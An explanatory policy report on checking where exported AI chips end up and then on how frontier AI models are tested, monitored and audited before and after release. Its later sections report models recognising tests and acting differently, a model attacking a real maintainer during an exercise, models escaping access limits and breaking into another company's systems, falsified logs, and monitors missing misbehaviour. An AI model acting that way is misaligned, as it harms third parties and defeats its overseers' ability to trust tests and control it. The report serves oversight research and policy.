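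Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, its researchers added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about half of them from the Super Micro case. They then reduced the total for allegations that may be false and increased it for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, they multiplied the likely number of black-market vendors in China by the likely sales of each, which gave a median of 700,000. Epoch AI compares these results with two earlier, lower estimates. The Center for a New American Security estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's both draw on the Center's.

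The export-side figure depends heavily on the share of smuggling that has been discovered. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 per cent, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for a range of 10 to 80 per cent. Feldgoise compares the problem to an iceberg whose hidden part might be half or nine tenths of the whole.

If the 25 per cent figure is right and every discovery led to a penalty, the deterrence condition implies that smuggling would be unprofitable only if getting caught cost at least three times the gain. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that penalties could begin at four times the value of the transaction, the Lokmat Times reported. That would be enough to deter a smuggler who sells at double the purchase price and so gains about the value of the transaction. In practice the condition is harder to meet, because some discoveries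 are newspaper stories that lead to no penalty and shell companies that have dissolved don't pay fines.

Counting chips can still help if somebody compares the count with deliveries. Epoch AI quotes press reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of the missing processors went to China. But it gives investigators a specific discrepancy to look into, which they would not get from visiting a single data centre where everything appeared to be in order.

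### Timing a chip's reply

Ping-based location verification replaces the visit with a measurement. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a request over the network. The chip replies with a signed proof of its identity, and the landmark measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the landmark. In general, for a round trip of t milliseconds,

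distance ≤ 150 × t kilometres.

The chip is usually much closer than its reply time suggests, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may only mean that the network was busy.

This is enough for some export questions. The Chinese mainland is more than 1,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore landmark within 10 milliseconds can't be on the mainland. Bangkok is about 800 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 5 milliseconds to rule China out. This is why supporters want landmarks close to the big data centres. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which favours the method, concedes that it is much less precise than GPS but argues that it is harder to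 falsify. GPS signals also penetrate data centre walls poorly.

A landmark can repeat the measurement as often as needed. Moving a rack of servers from Malaysia to China takes time, and the chips can't reply while in transit, so a chip that replies promptly from the approved place every day has probably been there all along. A replica can't reply at all because it has no signing key. A missing reply is therefore evidence that a chip may have been moved or replaced, although its owner may also have switched it off for repairs.

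Avellar points out that the method provides little information while chips are in transit or in storage, before anyone installs them. According to Grunewald, much of the diversion happens then. A verifier would have to decide how long a newly exported chip can go without responding before that becomes suspicious. Tracking devices are another way to monitor goods in transit. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put them in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted.

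The signing key is another weak point. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, so that a valid signature would no longer prove which chip had replied. They propose identifying chips by their physical characteristics instead, and in small tests they re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips. It is not yet known whether this would work across hundreds of thousands of chips.

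A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might serve an American company's customers or an intermediary with ties to China. Epoch AI notes that US rules generally permit Chinese customers to rent computing power abroad, with some restrictions. A ping can't detect prohibited use of a chip that stays in its approved location.

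The method looks cheap. IAPS estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports a higher IAPS figure for the landmarks, which would require 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Existing cloud servers might work instead, as they did in a demonstration with H100 chips. Spread across a million chips, even the highest figure would be $12.50 per chip per year, while the chips in the Super Micro case were worth about $30,000 each, based on Epoch AI's count.

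### Pings compared with visits

CSET published the most systematic comparison of the options in October 2026. Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen examined five kinds of method:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, estimates from the networks a chip connects to, and pings

They judged each by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

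Avellar is more favourable to video. She accepts that an owner could stage or synthesise a feed, but would still use remote walkthroughs directed by an auditor because they cost less than visits. The disagreement is partly about what the video call is for. A call can be useful despite its weakness if it is one of several checks and a suspicious call leads to a visit. CSET's stricter standard makes more sense if the call is the only check, as it could be for a company choosing the cheapest way to comply.

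The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of the two surviving methods and the number of diverted chips each would find. Physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. But the simulation covers only the range of assumptions the researchers chose, and running more scenarios doesn't show that those assumptions are right. A method can also find the most chips per dollar and still miss most of the diverted chips. Feldgoise said that pings have "serious limitations" and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

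Inspectors would still be needed alongside pings. When a chip stops responding, someone has to find out why, and the CSET researchers recommend physical inspections for this. Avellar proposes the same order, with pings first and video or on-site checks when something looks wrong. Officers would then spend their few visits on sites with a known anomaly rather than on shipments that looked risky on paper. This could improve both the choice of sites and the inspections themselves, since officers would know which chips to ask for.

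But it would also send more leads to a bureau that left 13 unsatisfactory results off its watch list when it had only a few hundred checks to manage. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls can substitute for institutional enforcement. The inspector general's evidence suggests they can't, though they can help a well-staffed enforcement unit decide where to look.

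### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House. The bill would require exporters to protect advanced AI chips with a "chip security mechanism" that helps to show whether anyone has diverted them. The mechanism can be outside the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Pings are another option, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, also lists company attestations, meaning a company's own statements.

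Supporters disagree about who would choose the mechanism. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* praises the bill for leaving the choice to companies, whereas Rehman reads it as giving the decision to the Commerce Department. The passage Rehman quotes supports the second reading because it directs the Secretary of Commerce to require a mechanism, but the Secretary could still let companies choose from several. CSET similarly recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets the four criteria. By CSET's assessment, a company's own inventory would not meet them.

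Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random. Rehman argues that audits should come at random or at very short notice, because otherwise the inspected party can move incriminating objects off-site before the auditors arrive. Rehman is right about the wording, but the reason fits chip exports less well, because there the incriminating evidence is that chips are missing. Chips that have gone to China will still be missing on the day of an announced audit, and a competent auditor who checks for each one should notice. A smuggler would instead need the advance notice to produce convincing substitutes. Random dates would make that harder, but a rule on how auditors must identify a chip would improve the bill at least as much.

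The time between checks also matters. Prosecutors allege that $510 million of servers went to China in a few weeks. By the time a yearly audit found such a loss, nobody could bring the chips back. The threat of an audit might still deter a company with assets to lose, but not one that intends to disappear. A mechanism that reports a loss within days is much more useful against such a company than an audit, however well the auditor chooses the date.

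The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposes the mandate. In July 2025 it and other industry groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full feasibility review first. In March 2026 the association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

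Foster wants the bill to pass, and a remark in a meeting isn't an engineering assessment, but the claim has some public support. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and confirmed to Reuters that it could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia would not elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling. A smuggler, unlike a customer who installs the tool, would want it to fail. Fleet Intelligence is therefore evidence that chips can supply location data, but only weak evidence that a determined owner couldn't falsify the data. The industry's word "untested" is easier to defend than "infeasible".

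Another complaint is the cost to honest companies, which Hoefer expects to spend money on tracking and on reporting false alarms while experienced smugglers keep smuggling. The bill would partly address the false alarms. It would have Commerce write a rule requiring a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, but only after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues for accepting an imperfect system because BIS has no reliable way to know where chips go after export, so even rough information would help it direct its investigators.

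Hoefer also fears that location features would give hackers a new target and a map of sensitive sites. According to Transformer, Nvidia mainly worries that foreign customers will stop trusting its products. Chinese authorities had already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China objected to the wider package of export measures. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund responds in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill must not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A ping also reveals only a rough distance and none of the data the chip is processing.

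That reply works better for pings than for records. Rehman notes that another clause would let Commerce keep a register of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and wants the register to be compulsory because it would help enforcement. But those records would also be the map that Hoefer worries about. A customer with reason to hide a data centre's location should be more concerned about a central list of addresses than about a measurement accurate only to within several hundred kilometres. Data centres cut off from the internet for security reasons can't answer pings, and would probably need on-site audits.

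The bill's supporters have tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House approved its version on 22 July 2026 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed one by October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In November, negotiators were considering including three chip bills, one of which was the Chip Security Act. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). Lawmakers were then still trying to get them into the final text.

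If the bill became law, checks would begin only after a delay. The 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to require security mechanisms, and the March 2026 version gives it a year. Commerce would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. On that timetable, a law signed in December 2026 might produce the first compulsory location checks at the end of 2027 and the stronger ones at the end of 2030.

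## Testing AI models before release

Pre-deployment evaluation is meant to find out what a company has built with its chips, since a location check can show only where they are.

Testers typically work on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some stage of its training. Some tests measure ability. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for instance, the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. Other tests measure behaviour by giving the model a task along with an opportunity to lie, cheat or exceed its instructions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside testers have mostly worked through an API, the interface that other programs use to call a model. These testers see what the model does but not the systems in which the developer trains and uses it.

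People treat the results of pre-release tests as evidence that the model in use is acceptably safe. That inference can fail in three ways. Customers may later get a different model from the one the testers examined. The model may behave differently when it detects a test. The developer's staff may also have started using the model before anyone tested it.

### The model that customers get later

The model tested before release can already differ from the one released. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, examined a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. Testers also switch off some safeguards, such as filters against hacking, to learn what the model could do if those safeguards failed.

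The difference between the model that was tested and the one in use can grow after release. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how well an audit result holds up over a year, the longest that employers in New York City can rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool. The study examined fairness rather than dangerous abilities, and the models were already on sale, but the problem is the same because a provider can change a model after it has been tested.

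Facchini had language models play a venture capital investor. Each model read a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied, which gave 216 profiles. Each model judged every profile 25 times, which took 5,400 calls. Facchini ran this audit in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later, when the models also judged five more pitches. In total, the audit made 248,400 calls to models from five providers.

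Of the four models in the 2025 audit, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available a year later under the same name and through the same channel. In 2025 it had offered founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua an average of €16,950 more than founders from less prestigious universities. In 2026 the difference was €12,966. The advantage of 0.30 standard deviations that founders with French names had in 2025 had disappeared. The prompts were identical to the byte, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the changes across the nine effects that Facchini measured (joint test, p = 0.005). The premium for an elite university barely changed over the next five weeks.

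This is good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but weaker evidence that any single bias did. None of the nine changes on its own passes the strictest test, which treats the 36 founder names as the sample rather than the thousands of calls. The answers are also not enough to tell whether OpenAI had altered how it served the model or had replaced it.

Each of the four models differed from its successor, although in three of the pairs the two measurements were also a year apart. The older DeepSeek model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more than the others it funded. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who checked only the sums paid to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

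One finding that did last was the premium for an elite university, which was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch, regardless of provider or date. Facchini concludes that the whole class of models shares the bias, but that its size depends on the model and date. An old audit can therefore be decent evidence that a bias exists but poor evidence of its current size.

Customers may not hear about a change in time to order a new audit. Facchini found that providers' stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from nothing to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model in the study, although their policies state six. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google disclosed this in its changelog, but a customer who looks only at the model's responses would not find out.

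### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Testing without notice doesn't prevent this if the model can recognize the test itself, as Volkswagen's software recognized emissions tests. Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, so they miss cases where the model recognizes a test but doesn't write that down.

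In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI traced when OpenAI's o3 came to remark during training that a task looked like a test of whether it would misbehave. They looked at a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks well. This stage aimed only to improve ability and came before any safety training. In tests of whether the model would misbehave, the share of samples with such a remark rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The share stayed at zero in tests of ability, so o3 had not simply begun to call everything a test of its conduct.

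OpenAI had not trained o3 on tests of that kind during this stage. The most likely explanation is that working out how a task will be graded helps a model earn rewards, and the habit carries over to these tests. According to the OpenAI blog post on the work, more recent training runs have shown a similar increase in reasoning about grading and oversight. A critic, in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, questions how Schoen and Nitishinskaya interpret the transcripts, and some passages are garbled enough to allow several readings.

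More reasoning about oversight did not clearly go with better behaviour. In one test, o3 had the chance to give a safety board a false copy of answers it had submitted elsewhere. It reasoned more and more about who might be checking, yet it misbehaved about as often at the end of the stage as at the beginning. In another test, which tempted it to falsify a log, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples between the end of that stage and release, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned to reason about oversight without showing it.

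Other research is just as mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which reasoning about being tested made models act covertly less often. It also describes models that scored as safer after training on documents about how evaluations work, even though they never mentioned a test.

During a UK AISI cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

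In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. When a model did not try, they noted the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
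|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
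| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | practical obstacles |

The two models at the bottom both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. GPT-5.5 might therefore attempt an attack where the obstacles were smaller.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also mentioned far more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they reliably act as intended. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment.

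The newer models differ from Mythos 5 in their training as well as in their awareness. They may have held back because they recognised the test. Better training may have made them refuse, even if they hadn't noticed the test. Or greater ability may have made them better both at spotting tests and at working out what was out of bounds.

Suppose a newer model was as inclined to attack as Mythos 5 but always held back when it suspected a test. For this awareness alone to explain the fall in the attack rate from 60 to 1 per cent, the model would have to suspect a test in about 98 per cent of runs. Counting the suspicions it wrote down couldn't rule this out, because it might also recognise tests without mentioning them. A better experiment would change only what one model believes about being tested and see whether its conduct changes.

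In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) wants Anthropic to report how a model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic's reviewers examined the model's internals as well as its output. They judged that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were 32 to 36 per cent. But cheema found little in Anthropic's report on whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

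A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools were returning fake results, so its 32 per cent may overstate what it would do on the real internet. But Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated when it attacked a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real, and the July incident strongly supports that advice.

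Questioning a model cannot replace observing its behavior. The researchers replayed the incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of this information, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every sample they observed. A test consisting only of questions would therefore have made the model look much better than it was.

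### Use inside the company before release

The risks from a model can begin before its release, because the developer's own staff may use it first. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that can write code and start training runs, often with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would nevertheless be enforceable only once a company released a system to outsiders.

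Charnock and colleagues recount that OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders had not yet meaningfully examined the OpenAI models. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour check before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, an earlier model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* draws on Anthropic's documents to show that the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic acknowledged that long tasks on networked computers, which worried it most, were hard to test in so short a time.

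The main American scheme for testing before release does little about this. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework, which federal agencies had until 1 August to design. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains how it should work. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners" (selected organisations given early access).

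The period for voluntary federal vetting is tied to a model's release to partners, which comes before its public release, so the government may see the model well before the public does. News reports such as PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) instead described the period as up to a month before public release. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

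The White House's executive order on AI expressly rules out compulsory licensing. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* reports that the White House denied that it was overseeing AI models. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* argues that taking part in the framework may still be close to compulsory, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer attention from national security officials.

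Even full participation would leave internal use largely unexamined. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the framework. If a company used a model internally for six months and then offered it for 30 days, officials could not test it until those six months had passed. They might never get to test a model that the company did not release, although developers can ask whether a model under development is covered.

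### What a test before release can establish

Testing before release is still worth doing, mainly because it comes before most of the harm. A developer that finds a dangerous ability at this stage can delay the release, add safeguards or restrict access. Once the developer has published the model for download, nobody can recall the copies.

Testers can also examine a model more closely than anyone monitoring how customers use it. Järviniemi and colleagues read the models' full reasoning, switched off filters and replayed one situation many times with a single fact changed. A company could hardly do the same to customers who rely on the model for their work.

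A positive result is hard to dismiss. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure proves much less, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or too little time, or it may have underperformed on purpose. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research, but UK AISI cautions that its method might not catch a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

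Positive findings about behaviour are less reliable, as GPT-6 Astra's fake tool results show. Negative findings also have a statistical weakness, because tests can miss rare misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves once in a thousand runs has about a 74 per cent chance of completing 300 test runs without misbehaving, but it would misbehave about a thousand times in a million similar uses.

A finding that a model can do something dangerous is likely to hold for longer than a finding that it can't. The model's successor will probably have the same ability, and the next update may add an ability that was missing when the model was tested.

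### Testing again, testing earlier and watching afterwards

Retesting a model after a material change is the most direct way to replace outdated results. Facchini wants changes to the model, rather than a fixed schedule, to trigger re-audits. Providers would have to announce those changes and label every response with the version that produced it. Repeating a simple audit need not take many resources. Monthly audits of one model from each of the five providers would take 324,000 calls a year, about 30 per cent more than the whole study used.

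Test results can be hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium for elite founders rose from 0.27 to 0.42 standard deviations between the two halves of a single run. Facchini attributes this to instability rather than an update, so an auditor who treated every change of 0.1 as a sign of a new model would have raised a false alarm. Tests for dangerous abilities also need scarce specialists and can delay each update. This gives developers a reason to call a change immaterial, and they largely make that decision themselves.

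Tests during training can catch a problem before the company starts using the model internally, and they can show how a behaviour developed, which a test of the finished model can't. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes work by Bharadwaj and Kirk on OLMo 3, an open model with public checkpoints. The model almost never remarked on being tested early in training. Such remarks became more common when it learned from example answers, less common when it learned from preferences between answers, and more common again under reinforcement learning. Testing only after the preference stage would have underestimated the final level.

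Each extra checkpoint takes staff and computing time, and a pause for testing leaves expensive chips idle unless the developer has other work for them. Outside testers would need access to some of the company's most closely guarded secrets. A clean result halfway through training is weak evidence about abilities that appear later. Acting on what the tests find is also risky. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training a model not to reason about oversight may only make it better at avoiding detection.

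Monitoring after release covers real use, including rare events that tests miss. In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, reviewers confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in roughly one conversation in 10,000. A test of 300 conversations from that traffic would have had a 97 per cent chance of finding no such reasoning. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues for continuous auditing after release because conditions and users change. It proposes estimating the risk that a system is breaking a set limit, rather than giving a single pass-or-fail verdict.

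Someone still has to choose the limit. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than white defendants, while its developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across groups. More monitoring would not have settled which standard of fairness should apply.

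The volume of records is itself a burden. After finding four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during supposedly offline security tests, Anthropic searched its transcripts for others. A first automatic scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then had to review in a second scan. The second scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Such a search can also miss incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of Anthropic's own incidents, separate from the one in July, because the model's false reasoning would have made its actions look justified.

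By the time monitoring finds a fault in a model, the fault may already have harmed customers, who may also depend on the model. Vadlamani and colleagues note that the developer then has no time to retrain the model from scratch, so has to patch it while it is in use. Because the patch changes the model, the model may need to be tested again.

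## Auditing AI developers: visits, annual reviews and resident evaluators

An audit of an AI developer examines the organisation, including who may approve a release, what staff do with unreleased models, how well the company protects those models and what happens after an alarm. It can therefore show how the company decides whether to retest a model after patching it, which no test of the model can reveal.

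In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the company behind it. The auditor may have examined only the best-behaved of the company's models. The company may have changed a filter or added a tool since the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe in combination, for instance when a program chains together many calls to a model that behaves well in a single chat. And the company may guard its public service carefully but leave the servers that store its models exposed, so that a thief could run a stolen model without the public safeguards.

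Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. If an auditor compares the computing power a company has with the uses it reports, a large training run that nobody mentioned will leave some of that power unaccounted for. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and under what pressure, helps the auditor decide how far to trust it.

Apollo Research, which wants to place its own staff inside AI developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development.

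### Four levels of assurance

An audit can mean anything from two weeks of testing to years of unrestricted access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level includes the access granted at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Testing through an API, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Undisclosed systems, and practice that differs from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
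| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use, interviews across departments | Problems in areas not sampled, and sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and to any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
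| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, and short-notice inspections by several teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are loose guesses. The limits on what each level can detect matter more. At the first two levels the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, so a good result does not rule out the staging described earlier. Only the upper levels are meant to catch deliberate deception, and they did not exist when the report came out in January 2026, so every audit available then depended partly on the company's good faith. Brundage and colleagues estimated that AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. In the meantime they recommended AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term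 goal for the leading companies.

The levels also differ in how long a period an auditor's claims can cover. After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-3 auditor could say that no undisclosed training run above an agreed size had taken place, because they had monitored the computing accounts throughout.

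Brundage and colleagues want the frequency of checks to match how fast the thing being checked changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year is enough. Training runs, releases and incidents should each trigger a review. Software should continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as a model's behaviour through its API and the settings around the model. A finding should lapse or drop to a lower grade when a condition it depends on no longer holds.

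This rule is sensible but hard to apply at the boundary between slow and fast. A company can keep the same written release policy for a year while its managers grant more and more exceptions to it. An annual review of the policy would find nothing new, so auditors would also have to sample individual decisions.

### The first evaluators on site

Charnock and colleagues use the term "embedded assessment" for a review in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. METR carried out the first in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the company's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR thought some of them would have been very hard for an outsider to find without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

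The second assessment followed the Hugging Face break-in. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved. They had planned two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to settle questions that earlier versions of their report had left open. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They still identified one of the models' main motivations, which was to understand how the program that scored their task worked.

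The Anthropic pilot and the OpenAI investigation were both narrow. The pilot covered one person's work on a subset of one safeguard, and the investigation began after the harm. But both support the case for access. At Anthropic, access revealed faults before they were known to have harmed anyone. At OpenAI, the evaluators could ask how the company had assembled its data and request more transcripts when the first set proved too limited, whereas someone who receives a prepared file may not know what to ask for.

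On-site evaluators can also compare what staff tell them with what the systems and documents show. This works less well if staff are guarded, and Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators can't see.

### When to come and how long to stay

In an ad hoc review, a developer invites evaluators only when it chooses to. These reviews can start quickly, which makes them useful for trying out a method. But the developer may invite evaluators mainly when it expects a favourable result, and nobody knows when the next review will take place.

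Periodic reviews take that choice away and let evaluators check whether the company has fixed earlier faults. A change made at a random time goes unexamined for an average of about six and a half weeks if reviews are quarterly, and six months if they are yearly. But the dates are predictable, so a company could stage what evaluators see.

Event-triggered reviews focus scarce specialists' time where risk has probably risen, such as after a change in a model's abilities or the tools it can use. Most of these events are visible only inside the company, so evaluators depend on the company to report them. A serious incident is hard to overlook, but a review triggered by one comes too late to prevent it.

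Unannounced visits give the best view of ordinary conditions, as the theory of inspection suggests, but they are awkward for AI developers. Visitors need security vetting, company laptops and supervision, and the company might have to pause or modify a large training run to accommodate them. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to resist such visits while they remain voluntary, and think surprise adds little where the thing under review is hard to manipulate. Vetting visitors months ahead and keeping only the date secret would remove some of the practical difficulty.

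Charnock and colleagues conclude that continuous assessment is probably justified already, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators who stay can follow a repair until it works and investigate an incident without negotiating a new contract. They also don't have to relearn the company's systems each time. The drawbacks are that both sides have to commit staff permanently and the evaluators may lose their independence.

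A resident evaluator with standing access can also open any log on any day, so the company gets no warning of what the evaluator will look at next. This gives the benefits of surprise visits without the trouble of organising them, but only if the evaluator doesn't need permission for each new request. The two companies that have promised to host evaluators differ considerably on that point.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since September

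In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged employee-like access. Amodei promised that it would be ongoing.

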